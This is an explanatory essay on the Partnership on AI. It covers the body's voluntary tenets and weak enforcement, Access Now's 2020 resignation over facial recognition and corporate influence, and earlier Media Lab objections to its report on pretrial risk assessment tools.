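# Access Now's and Baidu's departures from the Partnership on AI, and the limits of its influence over member companies

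## What is the Partnership on AI, and what does joining it commit a company to?

The Partnership on AI (the Partnership) is a non-profit organisation in which technology companies, universities, media organisations and civil society groups try to agree on good practice in artificial intelligence. Civil society groups are non-profits, independent of government and business, that speak for the public or for the people a technology affects. A forum with this mix of members is called a multistakeholder body, and the Partnership calls its members Partners. Large American technology companies set it up in 2016. Baidu, the Chinese search company, left in June 2020, and the digital rights group Access Now left that October. Access Now complained that the Partnership had not changed how its member companies behaved. Whether that complaint is fair depends partly on what the companies had agreed to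 when they joined, which was rather little.

### Founding and growth

At an IBM office in New York on 28 September 2016, researchers from Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society, which is still its full name. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, took part under its own name, so some accounts list five founders and others six. According to the press release in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), the founders would supply money and research resources. The partnership would recommend best practices and publish its research under an open licence, and did not intend to lobby governments.

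Intense competition among these companies was part of their reason for acting together. Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond and co-chaired the new body, explained in Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* that a company with slightly better algorithms wins more attention. That drives the whole industry to work faster, he said, and research on the social effects had not kept pace. Quartz, covering the same launch, thought a large part of the mission was to calm public fears about AI, and the companies could easily have had both motives.

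*Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group* (Vanian, 2017) reported that Apple joined four months later, on 27 January 2017. Many accounts, including one by VentureBeat in 2019, list Apple among the 2016 founders. The error is understandable, because IBTimes UK described Apple as a founding member in the month it joined. The Partnership has added to the confusion. Its older *Frequently Asked Questions* page credits researchers from six companies, including Apple, with the founding, whereas the ten-year timeline in its *Progress Through Partnership* names only the original five.

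Membership then grew quickly. In *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (2018), the Partnership's first executive director, who had worked on AI policy in the Obama White House, told a US House subcommittee that it had more than 50 member organisations, which had sent over 120 people to its working groups. Baidu became the first Chinese company to join in October 2018, and by the summer of 2019 VentureBeat put the total above 100. The Partnership stopped taking new enquiries for a while, and on its *Membership* page it asked interested organisations to come back in early 2021. It reported 128 Partners in 16 countries in its *2024 Annual Report* and more than 150 in July 2026 (Partnership on AI, 2026).

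The Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* lists partners including Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC, UNICEF and many university departments. The list does not include Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, or any of the large Chinese AI developers. Membership is voluntary, so any influence that comes from membership does not extend to companies that stay out.

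### How the work gets done

A small staff runs the Partnership's projects, and the Partners supply most of the outside expertise. In the early years they did this through working groups. Lyons told Congress about three of them, which covered labour and the economy, AI in settings where failure can kill or injure people, and fairness, transparency and accountability. Partners chose which groups to join, and each group had two co-chairs, one from a company and one from a non-profit. Much of the work was unpaid, which is a heavier burden for a small charity than for Microsoft. Lyons said the Partnership was preparing a programme to help civil society groups participate fully.

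Steering committees now do much of the same job. The Partnership set up one on philanthropy in 2024, with members from the Ford Foundation, the AI Now Institute (a research group often critical of the industry), Google's charitable arm and Amazon Web Services. In 2025 it added committees for Europe and for businesses that use AI. The board approves the overall research programme, but according to the Partnership's *Transparency and Governance* page, directors do not decide what an individual project concludes.

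The whole membership meets once a year, at what is now called the Partner Forum. The first meeting was in Berlin in 2017, and the most recent was in Geneva in July 2026, alongside a United Nations conference on AI governance. Partners get a place automatically, but others have to apply.

The Partnership mostly produces written guidance. In April 2019 it published an analysis of pretrial risk assessment tools, programs that score how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. Judges use the scores in deciding whether to detain someone before trial. The Partnership warned that the tools were not ready to replace cash bail and called for a suspension of their use. Its long-running ABOUT ML project covers how developers should document machine learning systems. In 2020 it launched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that has since passed 1,000 reports. In 2023 it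 published the Synthetic Media Framework, which covers the labelling and responsible use of AI-generated images, sound and video. That year it also published guidance on the safe release of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots.

Each piece of guidance is a voluntary norm, a standard that a company may adopt or drop without legal penalty. A binding rule, by contrast, is one that someone outside the company can enforce, usually by law or contract. The difference matters less if the people behind a voluntary norm have leverage, the ability to make a company do something it otherwise wouldn't. Customers who refuse to buy have leverage, and so do engineers who threaten to resign. The Partnership has no legal power over its members, so it can influence them only through informal leverage like this or through persuasion.

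### The terms of joining

Organisations apply to join, and the board votes on each application. Admitted companies make an annual contribution, which the Partnership classes as a charitable gift to the organisation in general, so a company cannot tie it to a project or claim services in return. The Partnership's older FAQ calls the same payments "membership dues". An earlier version of its governance page, written when Meta was still called Facebook, contains the same terms, so they very probably applied at the time of the two departures.

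A company also endorses a statement of principles. The Partnership on AI's *Tenets* states that members "believe in and endeavor to uphold" eight tenets, so a company promises only to try to uphold them.

The tenets are broad. Members will seek to ensure that AI benefits as many people as possible, will listen to the public, and are committed to open research and dialogue on the effects of AI. They believe that AI research should be accountable to a broad range of stakeholders and that people should be able to understand how AI systems operate. They will engage with the business community, and they strive for a culture of cooperation among AI scientists. The sixth and longest tenet has five parts, which cover privacy, respect for the interests of everyone AI may affect, the social responsibility of researchers, the reliability of the technology, and human rights.

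The human rights part comes closest to a prohibition, with members "opposing development and use of AI technologies that would violate" human rights or international conventions. But it names no technology and doesn't say who decides when a violation has occurred. If a Partner sold face recognition software to a police force, another Partner might consider the sale a clear breach of the tenet, and the seller might reply that its product is lawful and has safeguards. The tenets provide no way to settle the dispute. The accountability clause is weaker still, since members only state a belief that AI research "efforts" need to be accountable, without agreeing to answer to anyone in particular.

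The tenets have changed little in content or importance. Quartz printed them at the launch in 2016, Lyons attached the same eight to her testimony in 2018, and the Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) still credits the organization's community with helping to uphold them.

The published terms require nothing of a company beyond the money and the tenets, and joining creates no legal duty to behave differently. A company does not have to adopt the Partnership's guidelines, even those its own employees helped write. It also does not have to open its products to inspection or consult civil society groups before a launch. The Partnership on AI's *About Us* page lists activities for Partners, such as entering working groups and contributing to best practices, and describes all of them as things Partners "have the opportunity to" do.

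### Enforcement

The Partnership's published terms do not provide for monitoring Partners against the tenets, and they contain no complaints procedure, sanction or ground for expulsion. However, the governance page refers to bylaws without reproducing them, and non-profit bylaws often include some power to remove a member. If the Partnership has such a power, it does not advertise it to applicants or the public, so the power would not deter companies from breaching the tenets.

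The founders intended it to be this way. At the launch, Horvitz and his co-chair, Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, told journalists that the organisation was not a regulator and would not impose sanctions on a company that violated its ethics, as Quartz reported. The Next Web also noted that the Partnership had no power to control how anyone developed or used the technology. Yet Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, wrote of the need for "new models of open collaboration and accountability". The Partnership had groups, chairs and meetings for collaboration from the beginning, but no comparable arrangements for accountability.

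In recent years the Partnership has moved some way towards checking on companies. Organisations that sign up to its Synthetic Media Framework have to write a case study of how they applied it, and 16 of these had appeared by the end of 2024, from Adobe, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and others. This is the only obligation of its kind in the Partnership's public documents. It applies only to organisations that opt in to the framework, not to all Partners, and those organisations report on themselves.

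An outside check came with the Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). Its staff reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how 13 organisations were documenting the effects of their models in public. They looked at four practices:

- sharing information on how people use the models;
- enabling and sharing research on effects on society;
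- reporting incidents and violations of usage policies;
- sharing feedback from users.

On incidents, the Partnership's review rated the progress of the leading organisations as moderate and that of the rest of the field as limited, and concluded that the public still does not know how common serious incidents are. Here the Partnership did compare conduct with its own guidance and publish an unflattering result. But a company that scores badly loses only some reputation, and the review covers what companies disclose, a narrower question than whether they live up to the tenets.

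In July 2026 the Partnership announced a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will record what they are doing to make AI trustworthy, and an annual report assessing whether those actions have any effect. The public will be able to see the hub from spring 2027. Rebecca Finlay, the chief executive, said at the announcement that the field of responsible AI has plenty of principles and that "what it lacks is proof". The hub will rely on organisations' accounts of themselves, so much of its value as evidence will depend on how independent the annual report is.

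### How participation should change a company

The Partnership had no sanctions to make members act on its guidance. In a 2019 interview with VentureBeat, Lyons said the whole idea was that organisations would "feel compelled to enact these standards they're setting because they're helping to set them". A company will find it awkward to ignore a guideline its staff have spent months drafting. Lyons said this provided a measure of accountability "to a certain extent", and she hoped to develop other mechanisms alongside it.

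Lyons expected researchers and engineers, who make decisions about AI tools every day, to bring the change into their companies. The Partnership would give them information and resources and urge their employers to let them lead. She traced this approach back to the founding, saying that the Partnership was created by AI researchers who had known one another since their academic days, not by the companies' communications departments. The plan also included civil society groups, because she thought large-scale change required the most powerful institutions to sit at a table with the least powerful. She said power in those meetings was equal enough that companies could not veto work merely because it made them look bad.

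The theory is reasonable, since people do tend to feel some loyalty to rules they have written. But it relies heavily on the researcher who attends a working group. That person may have no say in whether a product ships, and the executive who does may never have heard of the guideline. The two parts of the theory also conflict. If companies have no veto, the Partnership can publish a recommendation that a company's own representatives opposed, and that company will feel little loyalty to it. The recommendations that would burden a company most are the most likely to be published over its representatives' objections.

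Lyons's interviewer raised the charge of ethics washing, which means using talk of ethics, or a seat on an ethics body, to look responsible and put off regulation. She agreed that people might come to see the Partnership as a "fig leaf for industry", but said that its work spoke for itself. Asked whether it might prove toothless, she replied that there was "absolutely that risk". She pointed out that six fierce competitors had needed a long time just to agree on a founding memorandum, and that the organisation had barely been operational for a year. She said that hard things take time, but conceded that there might not be enough of it.

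## Why did Access Now leave in October 2020?

Access Now is an international non-profit that defends people's rights online. It began in 2009 as an emergency team of technologists who helped people get back online during that year's Iranian election. It says it now runs a digital security helpline for activists and journalists, gives grants to small groups, campaigns against internet shutdowns and holds RightsCon, a large conference on human rights and technology. Business leaders attend RightsCon, and companies help fund Access Now, alongside foundations and development agencies. Access Now clearly had no objection in principle to dealing with technology firms, so its reasons for leaving the Partnership must have been more specific.

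Access Now gave its reasons in a short letter to the Partnership's leadership, published on 13 October 2020. It wrote that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking, and that membership had not changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It found the Partnership's publications of little use because members held radically different views. It also wanted outright bans on some technologies and did not expect the Partnership ever to agree.

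The complaints about civil society's role and the companies' attitudes concern a failure to influence the companies, while those about publications and bans reflect a disagreement over aims that would have remained even if every company had listened. Access Now kept the letter polite, thanking the Partnership for a good learning experience, and did not mention the companies' money or accuse them of controlling the organisation.

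### What Access Now expected when it joined

Access Now announced on 15 May 2019 that it was joining the Partnership, according to the list of posts in its *Fanny Hidvegi (Archived Bio)*. It was therefore a member for 17 months, longer than the "last year" it mentioned in the letter.

In the announcement, Access Now welcomed ethical principles such as fairness and the prevention of harm, but said they could "only be a first step". It argued that ethics was not enough as a policy tool, and that governments also had to enforce existing safeguards and develop new, binding ones. It still hoped to work through the Partnership to help write policies and best practices, research how AI affects human rights, and speak up for the groups most at risk. It also hoped to "create and enforce accountability mechanisms", although the Partnership had no existing means of enforcement.

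Access Now had just been through a similar exercise in Brussels. Fanny Hidvegi, its European policy manager, sat on the European Commission's High Level Expert Group on AI, which published voluntary ethics guidelines on 8 April 2019. In Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI*, posted the same day, Hidvegi and her colleague Daniel Leufer supported the values behind the guidelines. But they complained that industry had too much influence, because the Commission had appointed a majority of business representatives and only a handful from civil society. They also urged the Commission to set red lines, meaning uses of AI that should be banned whatever safeguards are added.

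Five weeks before it joined the Partnership, Access Now already believed that voluntary ethics could not replace law, that some uses of AI should be illegal, and that companies could dominate an expert body by outnumbering the other members.

The Partnership on AI admitted Access Now along with eight other organisations, including the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. In *New Partners To Strengthen Global Community of Practice*, the Partnership said it had chosen them for their ability to advance research collaborations. A group that joins to press for enforcement can work for a while with a host that wants its research expertise, but the two will judge the results differently.

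### Did civil society's role shrink?

In the letter, Access Now gave no examples, such as a meeting that excluded non-profits or a project that disregarded their advice, and it did not compare their role in 2020 with their role in 2019.

The membership figures offer little support for the complaint. In its 2020 annual report, the Partnership on AI counted 52 non-profits among its 98 Partners, along with 26 academic institutions, 17 companies and three media organisations. Companies were a small minority, unlike on the Commission's expert group. But a count of members is a poor measure of influence. Some non-profits are also close to business, such as BSR, a consultancy with a network of more than 250 member companies, which joined at the same time as Access Now. Nor is it possible to tell from a single year's count whether civil society's role was growing or shrinking.

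Other groups described a better experience. In the Partnership's *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020), Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, credited the Partnership with helping his organisation and others prepare for malicious synthetic media. A year later, Andrea Dehlendorf of the workers' group United for Respect called the Partnership's committee on AI and shared prosperity "a valuable forum". The Partnership chose these quotations for its own annual reports, so they are not a fair sample, but they show that some non-profits found the work worthwhile during the period Access Now was complaining about.

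The Partnership also planned to appoint a fellow in 2020 to help it include underrepresented perspectives in all its work. This suggests its leaders knew they had more to do to widen participation, although bringing in affected communities is a different task from giving existing non-profit members more say. On the published evidence, Access Now's claim of a shrinking role is possible but unproven. It may have been true only of the projects that Access Now cared about.

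The claim about the companies is more serious, because Access Now said it had joined in the hope of affecting corporate behaviour. It "did not find" that the Partnership had changed the companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society "on a systematic basis". Attitudes are hard to observe from outside, but systematic consultation should be easier, because a company that practised it would have a procedure for it. The Partnership did not require its member companies to have such a procedure, for example a rule that product teams talk to human rights groups before selling a surveillance tool.

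Access Now did not name any company that had refused to consult it, which weakens its complaint. But it was reporting that something had not happened, which is hard to show with an example. The Partnership's reply is therefore important, because anyone who believed the Partnership did influence companies could more easily settle the matter by naming a company and saying what that company had changed.

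### The disagreement over aims

Access Now wrote that it supported human rights impact assessments and red lines, "rather than an ethics, risk-based, or sandboxing approach". It explained most of this phrase elsewhere.

In June 2020, Access Now's *Trust and excellence* described a human rights impact assessment as requiring whoever wants to build or use an AI system to show that it does not violate human rights. Access Now wanted these assessments to be mandatory for every application, in business as well as government. A week after the resignation, Chander and Jakubowska's *Attention EU regulators*, a joint analysis by Access Now and the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), added that the assessments should be public and that people affected by a system should be able to contest them.

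For some uses Access Now thought no assessment could be good enough. Its proposed red lines included:

- indiscriminate biometric surveillance in public places;
- predictive policing;
- the general scoring of citizens;
- autonomous lethal weapons;
- systems that claim to read emotions from faces.

An ethics approach, by contrast, relies on companies to follow principles voluntarily. A risk-based approach sets stricter rules for more dangerous systems. Sandboxing usually means letting companies test products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed.

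Access Now set out its case against the risk-based approach most fully in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, published in February 2021. It argued that companies would weigh their own operational risks against other people's rights and would have an interest in playing down the dangers, and that regulators would overlook harmful systems wrongly classed as low-risk. It also believed that some uses were incompatible with human rights however carefully a company managed them, and objected that speaking of risk implies that safeguards can reduce it.

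The last argument is the strongest, but someone must still judge which uses to ban. The letter called for a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies "that enable mass surveillance", so lawmakers would have to decide whether, for example, a camera at a stadium gate does that. Access Now itself accepted that some form of risk assessment could follow an impact assessment.

These views were bound to cause trouble in an organisation devoted to best practices. Best practices are methods for doing something well, so they do not help people who think a company should not be doing it at all.

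### Facial recognition

The conflict became most serious over facial recognition. The Partnership held a series of workshops on the subject between September 2019 and January 2020, while Access Now was a member. It published the results on 19 February 2020 as *Understanding Facial Recognition Systems*, a clear technical primer written mainly for policymakers.

It explains that a system first finds a face in an image and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face's features. The system then scores how well this template matches stored ones, for example between 0 and 1. In verification, it compares the face with that of one known person, as when a traveller shows a passport. In identification, it searches for the face among many, as police might when looking for a suspect. The developer or user sets a threshold, and the system reports any score above it as a possible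 match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more real ones. Even a perfect score does not prove that two images show the same person.

An appendix lists questions officials could ask about a system, including whether the people in the database consented, whether accuracy varies between groups, and whether another method would achieve the same goal. But the Partnership declared specific policy recommendations "out of the scope" of the paper and told readers not to take it as the view of any particular member. Biometric Update's *Lawmakers need schooling on face recognition, say subject-matter experts* reported that people from affected communities had attended the workshops but that the Partnership did not name them.

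The primer is very useful to a lawmaker who wants to regulate facial recognition, but much less useful to one deciding whether to ban it, because the main arguments for a ban do not depend on the technology's errors. Amnesty International (2020), also a member, called in June for a ban on the use, production and sale of facial recognition for mass surveillance by police and other state agencies. It cited evidence that the systems made more mistakes with African American faces, but argued that correcting those mistakes might only increase the surveillance of people the police already watched disproportionately. It also feared that people would stay away from protests if a camera could identify them.

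The Partnership's members had opposing interests in facial recognition. VentureBeat (2020) noted that two of them, Amazon and Microsoft, were among the world's best-known vendors of the technology, although both had paused sales to American police that June. Three other members, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had led or supported campaigns for bans. The five could probably agree on how a match threshold works, and the Partnership published little more than that kind of explanation on the subject.

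Access Now blamed the "lack of consensus" for publications like this, but that is only part of the explanation. The Partnership on AI had stated in its 2019 annual report that it made "independent determinations" that Partners would contribute to but none could individually dictate. By its own account, then, it could have published a position against police use of facial recognition even if Amazon or some other members objected, and it chose not to.

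Access Now did not seem unhappy with the primer at the time. The Partnership on AI's press release for the launch, *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems* (2020), quoted Access Now as welcoming the effort to clarify definitions and dispel misconceptions as "an important contribution to the debate". Access Now also called for red lines in the same statement. Amnesty's Anna Bacciarelli went further, saying the Partnership's meetings had been "critical" to Amnesty's analysis of the technology.

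Eight months later Access Now wrote in its letter that the Partnership's outputs "have not been useful for our organizational priorities". This judgment looks harsher than its view in February, but it does not strictly contradict the earlier praise. A glossary can improve a public debate without helping a campaign for a ban, and people tend to be generous in a joint press release. Perhaps Access Now had hoped that agreed definitions would lead to agreed limits. Bacciarelli had called shared terminology a "vital first step" towards regulation and safeguards, but by October the Partnership had not taken a further step towards either.

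### Lyons's reply

Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, responded to the letter in an interview with VentureBeat. She said the Partnership was working closely with technology companies to change their behaviour, and she hoped the work would produce results over the following year. Consensus among such different organisations was difficult to reach, she said, and could not be rushed. She described the Partnership as a young non-profit that had "just had program work for two years" and would need more time to "really meaningfully move the needle" on industry practice.

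She did see some early results, saying that the Partnership had laid the groundwork and that corporate members had made "incremental choices" because of their involvement. She mentioned Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a deepfake detection contest. She also said that work on fairness, accountability and transparency had influenced how companies thought about those problems and handled them internally, but declined to name the companies or organisations involved.

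On facial recognition, Lyons said the Partnership assessed topics case by case to see where it could have the most impact, and would not be best placed to take a stance on every question. She said it tried instead to make sure that debates were well informed and based on evidence, and to equip its members to discuss difficult issues directly with one another.

Lyons is right that two years is a short time in which to change how Amazon or Facebook develops products. But Access Now had been a member for most of those two years, so it had seen much of what the Partnership had done. Her answer also comes fairly close to conceding Access Now's complaint that it had not seen companies change, since she replied that meaningful change was still to come.

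Her stronger claim cannot be tested because she refused to name companies. She may have had good reasons, since companies speak more freely about their failings when they expect confidentiality. But an outsider cannot distinguish a company that quietly improved its practices from one that sent someone to a few workshops and changed nothing. VentureBeat noted that the Partnership also rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers.

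The record supports the Partnership's claim that it chose its positions case by case. In 2019, besides opposing pretrial risk assessment tools, it advised governments to make it easier for AI researchers to get visas. It took another firm position in April 2020, two months after the facial recognition primer. The US attorney general, William Barr, had told prison officials to consider the score from an algorithm called PATTERN when deciding which federal prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic. An earlier version of PATTERN had put 30 per cent of white men in the lowest risk category but only 7 per cent of African American men. The Partnership published a paper arguing that officials should not use the tool in this way, and later described the episode in its annual report under the heading "Taking a Stand Against AI Misuse".

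So the Partnership opposed a particular use of AI, on grounds of racial bias, within weeks of an official's decision. That makes it harder to explain its silence on facial recognition by saying it was young or cautious. In its positions on visas, pretrial tools and PATTERN, the Partnership asked governments to change what they did, and easier visas would have helped its member companies recruit. Amazon and Microsoft would have lost business if facial recognition had been banned for mass surveillance. This fits the suspicion that the Partnership avoided positions that would hurt its corporate members. It also fits Lyons's explanation, because the Partnership had already built up expertise in criminal justice algorithms, and the ACLU and others were already making the case for a ban more forcefully than it could. Three or four examples are too few to show which explanation is right.

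The Partnership could have taken a position without calling for a ban. It could have treated facial recognition as it had treated pretrial tools, by listing minimum requirements and asking police forces to stop using the technology until they met those requirements. The questions in the primer's appendix would have been a good start on such a list. Access Now would still have thought this inadequate, because it wanted some uses banned whatever requirements they met.

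Lyons's defence of neutrality depends on the Partnership's value as a place where members deal with each other directly. The lack of an official view on facial recognition would matter less if companies and human rights groups were having serious conversations there, but Access Now had just reported that companies were not systematically consulting civil society. Lyons described what the Partnership was trying to make possible, but gave no example of a company that had changed its plans after consulting a rights group.

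*A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair* announced in December 2020 that Lyons would step down at the end of January to pursue a new opportunity. The statement does not mention Access Now, and there is no evidence that the two resignations were connected. Eric Horvitz, who chaired the board, praised work in five of the Partnership's programmes under her leadership, including the studies of risk scores, but did not mention the facial recognition primer.

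### Which complaint was enough?

The disagreement over aims was probably not enough to make Access Now leave. It had wanted red lines before it joined, and membership did not stop it from campaigning for them openly. In December 2019 it signed an *Open Letter* (2019) asking the French parliament and government to ban all use of facial recognition for security and surveillance. In May 2020 it was one of the 44 organisations behind the call in EDRi's *Ban biometric mass surveillance!* (2020) for an indefinite ban across the European Union. Amnesty, the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation also wanted bans, and they were still members when Access Now resigned.

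However, the disagreement may have become harder for Access Now to accept. When it joined in May 2019, the Partnership had just published its criticism of pretrial tools, and a human rights group could reasonably hope for similar criticism of facial recognition. The primer made that less likely. By October 2020, Access Now had concluded that the Partnership's outputs "cannot match or be brought in line with" its own positions.

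The failure to influence companies probably mattered more, because Access Now had joined to influence them. If Amazon had begun consulting human rights groups before each sale to a police force, Access Now would have had a strong reason to stay, even without a ban. But the failure to influence companies might not have been enough on its own to make Access Now leave. If the Partnership had endorsed a ban and the companies had ignored it, campaigners could still have told legislators that an organisation founded by Amazon and Microsoft agreed with them. Access Now believed it was getting neither benefit, though either could have justified the time it spent on the Partnership.

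Access Now also wrote that more governments were open to outright bans and that it wanted to work where it would have the most effect. This was partly true, at least in the United States, where Amnesty International noted that San Francisco, Oakland and two Massachusetts towns had restricted police use of facial recognition in 2019. The European Commission was preparing to propose a law on AI in early 2021. Lawmakers could pass binding rules, which the Partnership could not, and Access Now had limited staff time to divide between them.

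## Had other non-profit members complained before?

Nearly two years before Access Now resigned, researchers at the MIT Media Lab, an academic member of the Partnership, made a similar complaint in private. They believed the Partnership was softening criticism of pretrial risk assessment tools, and they urged the Lab's director to withdraw the Lab from the Partnership. He shared many of their doubts, but the Lab stayed. This is the best documented of the earlier disputes inside the Partnership, although most of the evidence comes from one of the researchers.

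### California's bail law

In August 2018 California enacted Senate Bill 10 (S.B. 10), which would have abolished cash bail. Under cash bail, defendants who can pay go home until trial, and those who cannot stay in jail. Human Rights Watch pointed out in *Comments on Proposed California Judicial Council Rules 4.10 and 4.40* (2018) that people in custody often plead guilty, whether or not they committed the crime, because that is the quickest way out.

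Under S.B. 10, every county would instead have used a risk assessment tool to sort people after arrest into low, medium and high risk. High-risk people would have stayed in jail at least until they first appeared before a judge, and local courts would have made their own rules for medium-risk people. The Judicial Council of California, which writes rules for the state's courts, had to decide how judges should use the scores. It released two draft rules for public comment in *Criminal Procedure*. Under one, judges would give the score "significant weight", but the draft did not define the phrase.

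Many groups that wanted to end cash bail opposed the law, including some that had sponsored the original bill. They feared it would replace one unfair reason for jailing people with another. Supporters hoped the Judicial Council's rules would fix the worst problems, so organisations that knew something about algorithms had good reason to comment.

### The Media Lab's objections

In November 2018, the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a collective statement to the Judicial Council, according to Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate researcher in the Media Lab's AI ethics group. The staff thought there was still room to influence the legislation, he wrote in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019).

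Ochigame and three colleagues raised serious objections in December. Their research had led them to oppose the tools altogether, and they did not believe technical adjustments could make the tools fair. One colleague wrote to the Lab's director, Joichi Ito, that the draft presented the matter as a technical problem that better datasets could solve. Another feared the draft would help legitimise the tools. A third thought that the Partnership gained respectability from its non-profit members and gave them no influence in return: "Neither ACLU nor MIT nor any non-profit has any power in PAI."

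The researchers' position was close to that of a grassroots coalition that included Black Lives Matter. The coalition argued that risk scores create a feedback loop. Police make more arrests in the neighbourhoods they patrol most, a tool trained on those arrests gives residents higher scores, and courts then jail more of them, which adds to the records used to produce the next scores. This loop would continue even if the records accurately showed whom the police had arrested.

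Ochigame proposed that academic and non-profit members quit, explain why in public and form an alliance of their own. A colleague suggested that the Lab give the money it spent on supporting the Partnership to groups doing more substantial work on criminal justice.

Ito agreed with at least part of the criticism. When David Siegel, the co-chair of a hedge fund, wrote to him suggesting that search and social media companies form a self-regulatory body, Ito replied that he did not feel civil society was well represented in industry groups. He wrote that the Partnership's people "water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms that did not seem to work well, such as risk scores for bail. Yet he kept the Lab in the Partnership. Ochigame blamed the comfortable relationship between universities and industry, and noted that Ito regarded Siegel as a potential funder. Ito did not respond to Ochigame's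 request for comment, so his reasons for staying are unknown.

Ochigame was a party to this dispute. He had volunteered with Critical Resistance, a prison abolition group in the grassroots coalition, and he stopped working at the Lab in August 2019 after Ito apologised for his financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He had little reason to be generous to Ito or the Partnership, but he quoted messages written at the time, which are better evidence than memories. Ito's message is especially strong evidence because he was criticising an organisation he still belonged to, although he was also arguing against self-regulation and the Partnership was a convenient example.

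The messages are good evidence of what the Lab's researchers thought of the draft, but weaker evidence of who was responsible for its cautious wording. None of the messages Ochigame quoted came from a member company, and he did not describe any company employee asking for a change. The Partnership's staff or other academics could have preferred that wording themselves.

Ochigame's article contains no comment from the Partnership, which does not appear to have answered him publicly. Mustafa Suleyman, its founding co-chair, did not respond to him either. According to Ochigame, Suleyman and Ito discussed in a January 2019 meeting how the promotion of AI ethics had become a "whitewashing" effort, though both said their original intentions had been nobler. The closest thing to a defence is an interview Terah Lyons gave VentureBeat some months before the article. She denied that companies could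 veto the Partnership's work and described it as a place where they had to bring their hardest questions and accept "a lot of scrutiny", but neither remark was about S.B. 10.

### The report of April 2019

The Partnership published its conclusions on 26 April 2019 in the *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*. The project had by then grown beyond California to cover the whole country. Between 30 and 40 Partners had suggested changes to the report or written parts of it, but the Partnership warned readers not to take it "under any circumstances" as the view of any specific member. It called the report an attempt to present the widely held views of AI researchers.

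The report sets out ten requirements for responsible use, which the Partnership described as largely unfulfilled. One is that the data must measure what the tool is supposed to predict. A judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit a serious crime, but no dataset records everyone who commits crimes, so developers use arrests instead. As an example of the problem, the Partnership noted that police are much more likely to arrest Black Americans than white Americans for marijuana possession, despite similar rates of use. Court attendance data have a similar flaw because they often do not distinguish a defendant who fled from one who had a family emergency or no transport.

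Another requirement is that developers measure and reduce bias in their models. The Partnership said accurate data would not be enough, and explained that two reasonable definitions of fairness usually conflict. Under one, a given score should mean the same probability of rearrest for every racial group. Under the other, people who will not be rearrested should be equally likely to get a wrongly high score, whatever their group.

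A made-up example shows why both are hard to achieve together. Suppose police later rearrest 60 per cent of the people a tool labels high-risk and 20 per cent of those it labels low-risk, in every racial group. In one group of 100 people, the tool labels 50 high-risk. Of the 60 people whom police do not rearrest, 20 had the high-risk label, or one in three. In a second group of 100, the tool labels only 25 high-risk. Of the 70 people whom police do not rearrest, 10 had the label, or one in seven. The label is equally reliable in both groups, but people who are not rearrested are more than twice as likely to have received it in the first group. A developer could even out these errors only by letting the label correspond to different rearrest rates in different groups. The Partnership accepted in the published text that the choice was partly a matter of law, policy and ethics, so it did not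 present better data as a complete solution, whatever the draft had implied.

The Partnership also wanted each tool to show how uncertain its predictions were. A 60 per cent chance of reoffending is a much more precise estimate if the likely range is 55 to 65 per cent than if it is 30 to 90. The Partnership told governments not to use any tool whose maker cited trade secrecy to hide how it worked, and to let outside researchers examine the training data.

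Besides the requirements, the Partnership advised officials on what to compare the tools with. A tool might be fairer than cash bail or a biased judge and still be worse than some other reform. The Partnership wrote that participants in its discussions widely thought the tools should be compared with other reforms. That view was compatible with the Media Lab researchers' conclusion that courts should not use the tools, although the Partnership did not adopt it.

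### One text, several readings

The Partnership opposed the tools more strongly in some parts of its report than in others. In the summary, it told jurisdictions to address the ten requirements "before further use", which VentureBeat later described as a call to suspend the tools. In the conclusion, it said jurisdictions could either stop using the tools in decisions to detain people until someone had shown that the tools overcame the problems, or try to improve them. The Partnership on AI's *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), the press release for the report, gives policymakers the same two options.

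Peter Eckersley, who worked on the project at the Partnership, explained why in *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, a note on his website with the same title as the report. The group agreed on what a tool would have to achieve to be appropriate, he wrote, but not on whether using such a tool could ever be appropriate. He added that most current tools failed most of the requirements.

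Both sides could accept such a list of requirements. Members who thought the tools were unjust in principle could expect that none would ever meet the requirements, while those who thought the tools might outperform biased judges could treat the requirements as work for developers. VentureBeat reported in April 2019 that members held both views. But an overwhelming majority of the experts the Partnership consulted agreed that current tools were not ready to help courts detain people without an individual hearing.

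According to Ochigame, the staff answered criticism of the draft with a "meek concession", adding that many experts believed nobody should be detained on a score alone, without a hearing. The words he quoted from the final statement appear almost exactly in the April press release, which suggests that the comment to California became the national report, or at least shared much of its text. Ochigame did not mention the much stronger sentence just before them in the release, which reports that an overwhelming majority of the experts thought current tools were not ready "for decisions to incarcerate human beings".

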